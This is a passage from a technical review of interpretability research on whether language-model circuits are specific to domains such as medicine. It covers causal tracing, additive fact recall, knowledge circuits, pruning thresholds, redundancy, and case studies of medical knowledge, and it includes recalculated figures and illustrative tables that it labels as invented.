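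Most of the improvement in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. On the two sets of science questions, it stayed between 2% and 5%. The science questions are the only tasks of the six that test knowledge from outside the prompt, so they are the best guide to what would happen in medicine. One question may be about magnets and the next about frogs, and there is no reason why both should use the same features. But reuse was equally low on the logical expressions, so low reuse is not unique to tasks that test knowledge.

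Features did have the practical advantage of producing smaller circuits. The average feature circuit had 226 features, about a tenth of the number of neurons in the average neuron circuit, and ablating it did about as much damage. A dictionary with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked. The result still depends on one set of autoencoders, which failed to reproduce up to 53% of the variance in some layers. The ablations did not remove whatever the features missed.

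### Two sets of science questions

None of the six tasks is medical, but ARC Easy and ARC Challenge both consist of science exam questions. They come from a single collection, which its creators divided by difficulty. If a model had a circuit for science, it should use that circuit on both sets.

The two science sets shared more of their circuits than any other pair. Their component circuits had an overlap of 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the model and method, but component overlap was high for many pairs, so the neuron circuits are more informative. Under EAP-IG and RelP, the two science sets had a neuron overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding parts that serve a whole subject.

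The result is still weak evidence for a science circuit, mainly because the researchers created the corrupted prompts by changing only the order of the answer options, so that the right letter changed from, say, B to D. The science is identical in both prompts, and the scores leave out whatever the two prompts have in common. If the question comes before the options, any component that retrieves the relevant science at the words of the question scores zero there. The remaining scores reflect how the model processes the options and chooses a letter, so the circuits probably describe how it matches an answer to its label more than how it determines the answer.

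CopyColors also asks for a letter and uses the same kind of corruption, but it has little neuron overlap with the science sets, so the format alone does not explain the result. However, besides format and subject, the two science sets have the same question style, similar question lengths and similar vocabulary, and the model has to answer from memory, whereas the answers to CopyColors are in the prompt. Comparing two parts of one benchmark resembles Sun's comparison of five random parts of one sports dataset, which mostly measured the stability of the method.

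Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. History questions in ARC's format would show how much of the overlap comes from recalling answers to exam questions in general. Science questions answered with a word instead of a letter would show how much depends on the format. If the neurons found on ARC mattered for science in both formats but not for history, they would be good candidates for neurons that handle science. The same design would work for medicine, where exam questions and clinical notes contain many of the same facts in different forms.

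### One head for diagnoses, discrimination and safety

Comparing a handful of tasks can reveal that a component is shared, but not everything it does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and surveyed every attention head in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each feature's direction then divides into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

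$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Here $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the highest values and read the texts that activated those features most.

They describe the features of head 2 in layer 9 as completing complex concepts, and list death and diagnosis, discrimination against LGBT people, problems and issues, feminism, and safety. A team that ran GPT-2 small on sentences about diagnoses could find this head, ablate it and see the predictions get worse, but that experiment would not show the head's role in sentences about feminism.

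Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads, like this one, do at least two different jobs, because all ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They checked one case without the autoencoder by ablating each head in layer 10 in turn. Head 2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to continue web addresses, and ablating it caused the largest loss on both tasks.

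They did not run such a check on the head with the diagnosis features, so its list of topics depends on their reading of ten features. Ten is a small sample, and the ranking favours features that come mostly from one head. The number of jobs a head has also depends on how broadly one defines a job. Another head raised the probability of words that fit the topic of the text. The annotator counted it as having several jobs because the topics were unrelated, but one could also call it a single "context" head. The diagnosis head is not specific to medicine, whether it has several jobs or one general job, such as completing phrases about serious social and personal matters.

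GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and larger models have many more heads that could be divided among tasks. The models Li and Subramani studied are 20 to 30 times larger and still use most of the same important components across tasks, but they are small too, with at most 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani note that a larger model might have enough capacity to give each task a stable and distinct circuit. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI and those for Colored Objects did not overlap, which is weak evidence for this possibility because it comes from only one pair of tasks.

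### Whether sharing is a defect

So far, a lack of specificity has counted as a failure of either the circuit or the method that found it. Li and Subramani point out that this assumes different tasks should have different circuits. Training may instead favour components that work in many situations, which could be why models generalize. For instance, a model can learn a new pattern from examples in its prompt, probably because it can apply the same operations for finding and linking information to material it has never seen. On this view, the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B are worth studying for their own sake.

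Merullo and colleagues similarly suggest that a fairly small number of general building blocks might explain much of a large model's behaviour. Their intervention is the best support for this, because they used knowledge from one task to predict how untouched heads would behave on another, which they could not have done with an overlap score.

This is a good reply to the objection that shared circuits are useless, but it doesn't support a claim about medicine. If a model answers medical questions using general components for retrieval and copying, a circuit made of those components explains something about the model but nothing specific to medicine. A developer who edits the weights of a shared MLP block to correct one drug interaction may also change the model's answers about history. Li and Subramani make this point about methods for editing facts, and add that it applies less to methods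 that adjust a single direction in a model's activations, because a direction can be much more specific than the component that contains it.

### Measuring the harm outside the domain

A study that claims to have found a medical circuit needs to ablate it and measure how much performance drops on non-medical prompts. Those prompts should match the medical ones in format, length and difficulty as closely as possible. If the medical prompts are multiple-choice questions, the others should be multiple-choice questions about subjects like geography or law. Otherwise, a circuit for choosing answer letters will look like a circuit for medicine.

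This test can mislead if one subject is simply more fragile than another. The figures below are invented.

| Ablated circuit | Accuracy lost on medicine | Accuracy lost on geography |
|---|---|---|
| Found on medicine | 40 points | 15 points |
| Found on geography | 38 points | 14 points |

Removing the medicine circuit (top row) damages medicine far more than geography, but removing the geography circuit damages medicine almost as much. Medical questions are easier to disrupt, perhaps because the model was less certain of the answers. Li and Subramani's specificity gap accounts for this by comparing the effects of different circuits on the same task. Here the gap for medicine is 40 − 38 = 2 points. If the two circuits were specific, the losses would be large on the diagonal, such as 40 points for medicine and 35 for geography, and small elsewhere.

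The team would also have to keep the circuits small enough that the model can still do something after the ablation. Preferably, it would measure the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy, so that differences remain visible once accuracy has fallen to chance. As a control, ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks would show how much harm comes from losing capacity alone. This requires enough MLP blocks outside the circuit to form the control.

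## Measurements of how many components share the recall of a fact

A circuit could work for every rewording of a prompt, be specific to medicine, and still account for only a third of what a model does when it answers a medical question. How likely this is depends on how models recall facts, because a domain like medicine consists largely of facts. A small circuit can describe how a model produces "asthma" after "wheezing" if only a handful of components are involved, but it will leave out much of the process if several hundred each contribute a little.

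Researchers have published evidence for both pictures. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure a component's contribution and where they stop counting.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known evidence that facts have a location inside a model. They applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", they corrupted the token vectors of "The Space Needle" with random noise and then restored one activation at a time. An activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle".

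On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

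Restoring the best single state repairs only 47% of the damage (8.7 out of 18.6). That state is the running total at one token, so it includes everything that the first 15 or so layers have added there. With 25 attention heads and one MLP block per layer, that is the output of roughly 400 components. The peak shows that the information passes through this point, but many components may have supplied it.

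The indirect effects overlap, so they aren't shares of a whole either. The running total after layer 15 contains almost everything in the total after layer 14, so the same information counts toward both effects. The effects of all states could add up to far more than 18.6 points, and subtracting 8.7 from 18.6 doesn't give the contribution of the other states.

Measuring the effect as a probability also makes weak contributors look weaker than they are. Suppose noise leaves the right answer 4 logits behind its only rival, and four components would each add 1 logit if restored. Restoring one of them raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 points. Restoring all four raises it to 50%, a gain of 48 points. Each component supplies a quarter of the logit gain, but restoring it alone recovers only 6% of the probability gain.

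Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis with ROME, a method that edits facts by changing the weights of a single MLP block. On a test with 10,000 facts, 99.8% of its edits took effect. This shows that one block can hold a new association strongly enough to determine the answer, but not that the model had stored the old association in one block. The researchers did not claim that it had. They suggested that several middle layers build up the information together, and that any one of them could hold a given fact.

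### Patching several layers at once

The 6.6 points for MLP outputs come from restoring several neighbouring layers together, a technique called sliding window patching. Zhang and Nanda compared it with restoring one layer at a time and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with the same kind of noise and measure that Meng and colleagues used, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks of the summed single-layer effects. The peak for single layers was fairly weak.

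They suggest two reasons. Several blocks may together perform a step that none can perform alone. Restoring a whole window may also stop corrupted information from passing between the blocks inside it, which restoring one block can't do. The curve of the probability scale probably also contributes, as in the example with four components. It can't be the whole explanation, because windows typically had a peak at least 20% higher on all the measures they tried, including the logit difference.

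The effects of single blocks understate what the blocks do together, so a researcher who measures blocks one at a time and discards those with small effects may lose more than their individual scores suggest. Measuring a window of blocks captures their combined effect, but a peak in that effect is weak evidence about any one block inside the window. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. The same caution applies to any map of the layers where a model stores medical knowledge.

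The apparent concentration on the last token of the subject also depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another one, MLP blocks had 4.33 times as much effect at the last subject token as at the middle ones when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. When they added noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

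Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In IOI, the corrupted prompt already lowers the probability of the right name to 0.03, so a harmful head can't lower it much further. One of the two negative name movers went undetected for this reason.

### Recall as a sum of weak pushes

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that no single mechanism recalls a fact. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations (the kinds of link a fact expresses, such as being in a country or playing a sport). Because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, they could multiply each output by the model's final matrix to measure how much that component directly added to each word's logit. They could also divide a head's contribution among the tokens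 it attended to.

They found four sources of the answer:

- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the names of many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both parts and combine the two effects.
- MLP blocks at the last token raise many countries, again without favouring the right one.

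Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" ends up with 4 and each of the other words with 2, so the two heads pick out the answer only when their outputs are added. The subject heads can work without information about what is being asked. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

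Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares exclude several components that suppress the answer. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) rose. The table gives the increase for four of the relations.

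| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Removing the relation heads raised the loss for countries from 0.51 to about 4.1, which means the probability of the correct answer fell from 60% to under 2%. For nutrients, removing them barely changed the loss. Even in one small model, then, different kinds of facts depend on different mixtures of the same four sources, so a circuit found on one medical relation could misstate how much each source contributes to another.

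The additive account also shows that comparing a pair of contrasting prompts leaves out components that contribute to the answer. Relation heads and MLP blocks supply 54% of the answer's logit without favouring the right country over others, so most of their contribution cancels when a researcher swaps the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower and measures the logit difference between "Italy" and "France". The clinical-language head in the invented asthma example has the same role. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI study, which explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names but not why it produces a name at all.

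However, their figures describe only the final step and don't count the effects a component has through later components. The percentages therefore omit the MLP blocks that process the subject in the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues found the largest effects. The 30% share is also a total for all MLP blocks, so it could come from three blocks or thirty. The evidence for additivity supports the claim that several kinds of component contribute, which is weaker than the claim that several hundred components do.

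The dataset is also small and consists of facts with short, clear-cut answers, such as sports and countries. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads did favour the right answer, because earlier heads had copied information about the subject to the words the relation heads attended to. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms they found may differ with scale, and they expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

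### Compact circuits for single relations

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, report results closer to the idea that each fact has a small circuit. They replaced the edges of GPT-2 medium with zero one at a time, and permanently removed an edge if the log probability of the right answer fell by less than a threshold. This gave one circuit for each of 14 relations, with 92 to 573 edges. GPT-2 medium has about 81,000 edges even if we count each pair of connected components only once, so each circuit contains less than 1% of the model's edges.

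They tested each circuit alone and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most probable next words. For almost every relation, they built the circuit from facts on which the full model always passed this test, then tested it on other facts. The table gives the pass rate for seven relations and the average for all 14.

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
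|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person → native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Occupation → gender | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Landmark → country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country → language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Fruit → colour inside | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Country → capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjective → antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

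Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout, so the search does better than chance. But circuit size and performance were little related. With 92 edges, the model still recalled 76% of people's native languages, while with 433 it still recalled only 20% of the colours of fruit.

In the last row, the circuits appear slightly better than the full model on new facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components may impair the full model. But that average includes several relations the full model did very poorly on. In the six relations where the full model passed on at least half of the new facts, it averaged about 0.81 and the circuits 0.64.

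The test is also lenient. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but few languages are widely spoken, so a circuit that ranked the ten most common languages highest for every country would often pass. Relation heads produce roughly that kind of output. The rise from 0.16 to 0.75 may therefore mean that the circuit kept the heads that promote languages in general but lost some of what connects a particular country with its own language. Comparing the circuit's score for the right language with its scores for other languages would settle this.

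Pruning by a threshold can also hide a large loss. The team tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 and chose among them according to the type of knowledge. If removing each of 500 edges lowers the log probability of the answer by 0.009, a search with a threshold of 0.01 removes all of them. If their effects add up, the log probability falls by 4.5 and the answer keeps about 1% of its original probability. The answer could still be among the top ten if competing tokens also became less likely.

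The study's description of recall is closer to the additive account than its small circuits suggest. In GPT-2 medium and large, the answer rose gradually in rank over many layers, and the researchers describe knowledge as distributed across the heads and MLP blocks of several layers. In TinyLlama, a newer small model, the answer's rank rose more suddenly. For "The official language of France is", they also found heads that attend to the subject and heads that attend to the relation. Removing one of the subject heads made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more probable, as expected if the relation heads still raised the probability of languages in general.

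The two studies therefore disagree less about which components matter most than about what the rest do. A test that only checks whether the answer is in the top ten can't resolve that disagreement.

Yao and colleagues also give a reason for caution about evidence from editing. After they used ROME to change an answer to "Intel", a later head picked up the new information from the subject and carried it forward. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the maker of Windows server. They suggest that an edit may add a strong signal to the circuit without changing what the model had stored. That would explain why editing one block works even if the original fact depended on many.

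### A grammar task in about 200 neurons

A more recent study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives convincing evidence of a compact mechanism. They looked for the MLP neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. They varied the circuit's size instead of choosing one threshold, and measured two things at each size.

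One is faithfulness, with mean ablation of all neurons outside the circuit. The other, which they call completeness, is the share of the model's preference for the right verb form that remains when they ablate the circuit itself and keep everything else:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $\bar{C}$ is the model without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the same logit difference as the full model, and a completeness of 0, because removing it lowers the logit difference to that of the fully ablated model.

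Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both ideals. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the researchers count a neuron separately at each token, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total. They replaced only neurons and left attention running, so the figure doesn't measure how many attention heads the task needs.

The number of components also depends on the unit counted. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of its neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. The output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a single neuron can change all of them, so a mechanism that consists of one neuron can look like thousands of small contributions.

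On the same model and task, scoring neurons with integrated gradients, the averaging technique behind EAP-IG, required more neurons than scoring them with relevance patching (RelP) to reach the same faithfulness. Some of the apparent spread across neurons therefore came from ranking them incorrectly.

This result can't be applied directly to medicine, because agreement follows one simple rule, whereas facts have to be learned one by one. Arora and colleagues also examined a task closer to factual recall, in which the model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to the state, and manipulating them changed the answer, so a few neurons can control the recall of a fact. This doesn't show that only those neurons take part in the recall, since a strong push on a few neurons can override hundreds of others that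 normally contribute.

### What a cut-off leaves out

Suppose that 10 components each add 0.2 to the logit difference for a medical fact and 200 others each add 0.01. Each group contributes 2.0, for a total of 4.0. A researcher who keeps only the components with an effect of at least 0.05 gets a circuit of 10 components that accounts for half of the total effect.

Removing all 200 weak contributors has as much effect as removing the 10 strong ones. But removing just one of the 200 lowers the logit difference by 0.25%, which would be hard to detect against the variation between prompts, so no single one would seem worth keeping.

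Weak contributors also make circuits look unstable. If the researcher keeps the top 50 components instead, the circuit contains the 10 strong ones and 40 of the 200 weak ones, and small errors in the scores determine which 40. Two searches on the same model would share the 10 strong components and, by chance, about 8 of the weak ones. That is 18 out of 82 distinct components, an overlap of 0.22, even though the mechanism is the same. This could explain some of the low overlap between circuits for different templates.

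### Components that cover for each other

Adding up the effects of individual components assumes that each has the same effect whether or not the others are present. This assumption fails when either of two components can supply the whole answer. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so ablating components one at a time gives both a score of zero, even though removing both destroys the answer.

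The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave much like B, since they take over only when an ablation removes the regular name movers. An experiment that removed only the regular heads would therefore underestimate their normal contribution. Chughtai and colleagues note that earlier work found the same kind of self-repair in factual recall, called the hydra effect. They avoided it by cutting only the direct path from a component to the logits. Later components still received the usual signal, so the cut did not trigger self-repair.

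Yao and colleagues pruned edges one after another, a method that leaves out redundant components. Suppose components A and B can each produce the answer alone. If the search tests A first, it removes A because B still produces the answer, and it then keeps B. In the reverse order, it keeps A. Either way, the resulting circuit works perfectly alone but omits an equally capable component.

Measuring both faithfulness and completeness can reveal these situations, as the following invented cases show.

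| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model uses | 1 | 0 |
| The 10 strong components out of 210 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, when either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 |
| A, when the model needs both A and B | 0 | 0 |

When effects are additive, the two scores sum to 1. A higher sum suggests redundancy, and a lower one suggests components that work only in combination. Faithfulness alone doesn't distinguish the complete circuit in the first row from the redundant one in the third. This matters to someone who wants to make a model forget a dangerous fact, because removing the third circuit would leave the fact intact.

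### Telling a spread-out mechanism from a poor measurement

If a team needs thousands of components to reproduce a model's recall of a fact, the recall may really be spread out, or the team may have ranked the components badly. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size helps to separate the two explanations, especially when the team compares several scoring methods. If a better method reaches the same faithfulness with far fewer components, as RelP did for agreement, the earlier spread was partly a measurement error. Finding a small circuit that scores well on both measures proves that a compact mechanism exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because the components may still be poorly ranked.

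Joint ablation gives more direct evidence that the spread is real. The team removes all components below its cut-off at once and compares the damage with that from removing random sets of components that matter even less, matched in type and number. In the example with 210 components, removing the 200 weak ones would halve the logit difference. If their scores were only noise, removing them would barely change it. The team should repeat the test with more than one kind of ablation.

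A single circuit size means little without the threshold used to choose the circuit's components. The first model from the example has the same total, 4.0, as a second model in which 40 components each add 0.1.

| Share of the effect kept | 10 strong and 200 weak components | 40 equal components |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 130 | 32 |
| 90% | 170 | 36 |
| 100% | 210 | 40 |

The first model seems to have the more compact mechanism at 50%, but at 80% it needs four times as many components as the second. Two teams could therefore both measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about which model concentrates its knowledge more, if one used 50% and the other used 80%.

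Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, observed a change of this kind in real networks. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared three groups of models that had received different training before a final stage of reinforcement learning. For one type of circuit, they kept the smallest set of parts whose loss stayed within a given budget. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.08 changed how the groups ranked by circuit size.

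*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* also shows how an unreported rule for breaking ties can create a result. The researchers selected the ten attention heads with the highest scores in an ordinary model and in one where 75% of the weights were zero. Many heads had equal scores. When the program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list, the two sets had an average overlap of 0.666, which would suggest that the models rely on largely the same heads. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. In July 2026, the paper's abstract still described the set of selected heads as stable, but the later text corrects this.

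High overlap can be uninformative even without ties. Repeated searches on the same network produced circuits that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size in the sparse network overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always state which circuit they are reporting, how they extracted it, the pruning threshold, the rules for scoring and breaking ties, and a random baseline. Their numbers come from small networks that handle only logic, so those numbers don't apply to language models. The advice is still relevant, because a report that a medical circuit has "50 components" is hard to interpret without this information.

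### From one fact to many

Even if a model recalls each fact with a few components, it may need many for a whole domain. Suppose each medical fact depends on 10 neurons, 6 shared by all the facts and 4 used only for that one. For 1,000 facts, the model would need 6 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,006 neurons. If all the facts shared 9 of the 10, it would need 1,009.

Yao and colleagues found that the circuits for different relations share some components. In GPT-2 medium, one head appeared in the circuits for several relations that involve countries, and another appeared in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies. They also studied questions that combine two facts, such as the official currency of a person's home country. The circuit for the combined question contained 83% of the components and 63% of the edges in the circuit for its first step, and 70% of the components and 45%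 of the edges in the circuit for its second.

These figures don't show that the facts share a mechanism, because some components, especially MLP blocks, appear in circuits for almost any task, and the percentages aren't compared with those for unrelated facts. To test whether a domain such as medicine has a compact circuit, researchers could find the neurons for one medical fact after another, at a fixed level of faithfulness and completeness, and keep a running count of the distinct neurons. If the count levels off after a few hundred facts, the model has a common mechanism small enough to describe. If it keeps rising in proportion to the number of facts, the domain has no compact circuit, even if the circuit for each fact is small.

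## Case studies of medical knowledge in language models

Published work on medical knowledge is still far from such a count. Some studies trace individual features or connections, but only for a few prompts or one kind of question. Others cover symptoms, diseases and drugs together but can only narrow the location of that knowledge to a range of layers.

### Two questions about epilepsy

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 research abstracts about epilepsy, then patched single layers to find where the model stored what it had learned. The paper concludes that a definition is stored in one place, while associations between facts are spread over many layers. Its subtitle calls the work a proof of concept, and the conclusion is based on three reported experiments with two questions.

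The association question is about what interictal epileptiform discharges (IEDs), a kind of abnormal brain activity between seizures, indicate. The right answer is an increased risk of seizures, and the wrong one is a risk of cognitive dysfunction. The definition question is "What is IEDs?" In both cases, the clean prompt consists of the question and the right answer, and the corrupted prompt consists of the question and the wrong answer. The score is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens. Recovery is then

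$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Two of the three percentages in the paper don't follow from this formula. The last column below is recalculated from the scores Bahador reports and does not appear in the paper.

| Question, layer patched | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Printed recovery | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association, first feedforward layer | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.43 | 56% | 70% |
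| Association, "convolutional" layer | 0.1261 | −1.4626 | −0.0899 | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Definition, final output layer | 2.1928 | 0.9691 | 2.1928 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the formula gives 0.77 / 1.10, or 70%. The printed 56% is close to 0.43 / 0.76, which leaves out the corrupted score. In the second row, patching closed 1.3727 / 1.5887 of the gap, or 86.4%, and 13.6% is the share that remained. This layer therefore had a large effect, although Bahador reports a marginal one.

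The label "convolutional" is also misleading, because GPT-2 has no convolutional layers. The layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the dimensions of the first half of an MLP block, and a popular software library calls such layers "Conv1D". The first two rows therefore probably describe the same kind of layer, and perhaps the same layer. Their clean and corrupted scores differ even though they use the same question and answers, and Bahador doesn't explain why.

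The 100% in the third row is guaranteed by how the score is computed. The final output layer produces the logits, and the score depends only on them. Copying this layer's clean output into the corrupted run therefore restores the clean score for any question, wherever the model stored the answer.

All three experiments also take the logits from the last position of the prompt, after the answer, where the model is predicting what follows a finished answer. The score compares the logits for the words of each answer when the prompt already ends with one of those answers, which is a poor guide to whether the model could have produced the right answer from the question.

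These results therefore don't support the claim that definitions are localized and associations are distributed. Patching one layer recovered most of the score on the association question, and the only layer reported for the definition question was one where patching was bound to succeed. A fair comparison would patch the same layers for both questions and read the logits at the position where the answer should begin.

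### Graphs of single diagnoses

Researchers can also trace a single answer back through the features that contributed to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks but has sparsely active features in place of neurons. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer. Finally, they pruned the graph to its most important paths.

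In their introductory example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that skips "Texas". The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers checked it in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

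One medical example concerns preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Here, an attribution graph can help show whether the model forms a diagnosis internally before using it, as it forms "Texas" before answering "Austin". This is closer to what a doctor would want to know than a list of attention heads. But the graph covers only one description of one patient, and a patient with a broken wrist would need another graph with mostly different features.

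Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect that it operates in other contexts too, but can't guarantee it. They also found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even a hundred medical graphs selected this way would mostly cover questions that the model answers in a way the method can trace.

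Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, drew such graphs for diagnoses by Gemma 2 2B before and after training it on about 24,000 medical examples. They report two mechanisms that operate in parallel. In pattern matching, features for the symptoms directly make the diagnosis more likely. In multi-hop reasoning, the symptom features act through intermediate medical concepts. In one example, the model correctly diagnosed diabetes before the extra training, mainly by pattern matching.

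Before the training, the model got an HIV case wrong. Fever, weight loss and thrush all pointed directly to HIV, but the model gave more weight to a chain that led from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis. The chain is medically false, since a different bacterium causes tuberculosis. After the training, the main path led from viruses and pathogens through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV, and the model answered correctly.

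If both mechanisms are common, a search for "the diagnosis circuit" may return a mixture of the two. A template that lists textbook symptoms could favour pattern matching, and a circuit found on it might fail on a patient whose unusual description requires the intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of failure on new wordings in grammar tasks, but here it would have a medical reason.

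There is still little evidence for this. Tan and colleagues labelled correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in only 10 examples, and they acknowledge that their account depends on case studies. They describe no experiment that suppresses the "immune deficiency" features to see whether the model becomes less likely to predict HIV. The training raised accuracy on a benchmark of unusual patient cases from 50.79% to 52.27%, so if it corrected many diagnoses, it must have made nearly as many others wrong.

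The before-and-after comparison has another weakness. To save computing time, the researchers adapted existing transcoders to the newly trained model. They first trained the transcoders on the same medical examples, with the right answers as targets, and only then fitted them to the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Some of the improvement in the HIV graph could therefore come from what the transcoders learned. Suppressing features in the model itself would help rule this out.

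### A hundred questions about research abstracts

Xilin Wang's undergraduate thesis at Brown University, *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models* (2025), comes closest to the usual way of finding a circuit. Wang took 100 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset of research questions that a model answers with "yes" or "no" after reading a paper's abstract. One question is whether mitochondria play a role when the leaves of the lace plant change shape. Wang scored the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with edge attribution patching and kept the 10, 32 or 100 highest-scoring edges. Wang then trained the model further on 211,300 artificially generated questions in the same format and repeated the search.

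The two circuits had 100 edges each and shared 17, a Jaccard overlap of 0.09. They contained 55 and 56 attention heads and shared 28, a Jaccard overlap of 0.34. The model has 512 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about six. Fifteen of the 16 MLP blocks appeared in both circuits. Wang suggests that the MLP blocks are stable feature extractors that may hold critical biomedical knowledge, and that the heads adapt to the task.

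The thesis includes no non-medical task that could test whether the MLP blocks in its two biomedical circuits hold biomedical knowledge. Li and Subramani also found most MLP blocks in the circuits for addition and logical expressions, so we would expect to find them in the biomedical circuits even if they held no biomedical knowledge.

The design also excludes most of the model's medical knowledge. Wang made the corrupted prompt by deleting the abstract and keeping the question. Edges therefore score well when they carry information from the abstract to the answer, while anything the model recalls from the question alone cancels out. The resulting circuit describes reading comprehension on biomedical material. Wang chose this design on the grounds that what a model recalls is harder to trace than its use of a text.

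After the extra training, the reported logit difference between the right and wrong answers was 2.17 with the abstract and 1.44 without it. Two thirds of the right answer's lead therefore existed without the abstract, and the edge scores don't explain that part. Some of it may be a tendency to answer "yes". The newly trained model answered "yes" to 99% of the questions where that was correct, but also to most of the others, which Wang attributes to an imbalance in the training data.

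Deleting the abstract removes the evidence but also makes the prompt much shorter, so an edge can score well because it responds to the presence of a long text. Replacing the abstract with one about another disease would avoid this. Wang proposes changing individual biomedical terms in future work, which would be even more precise.

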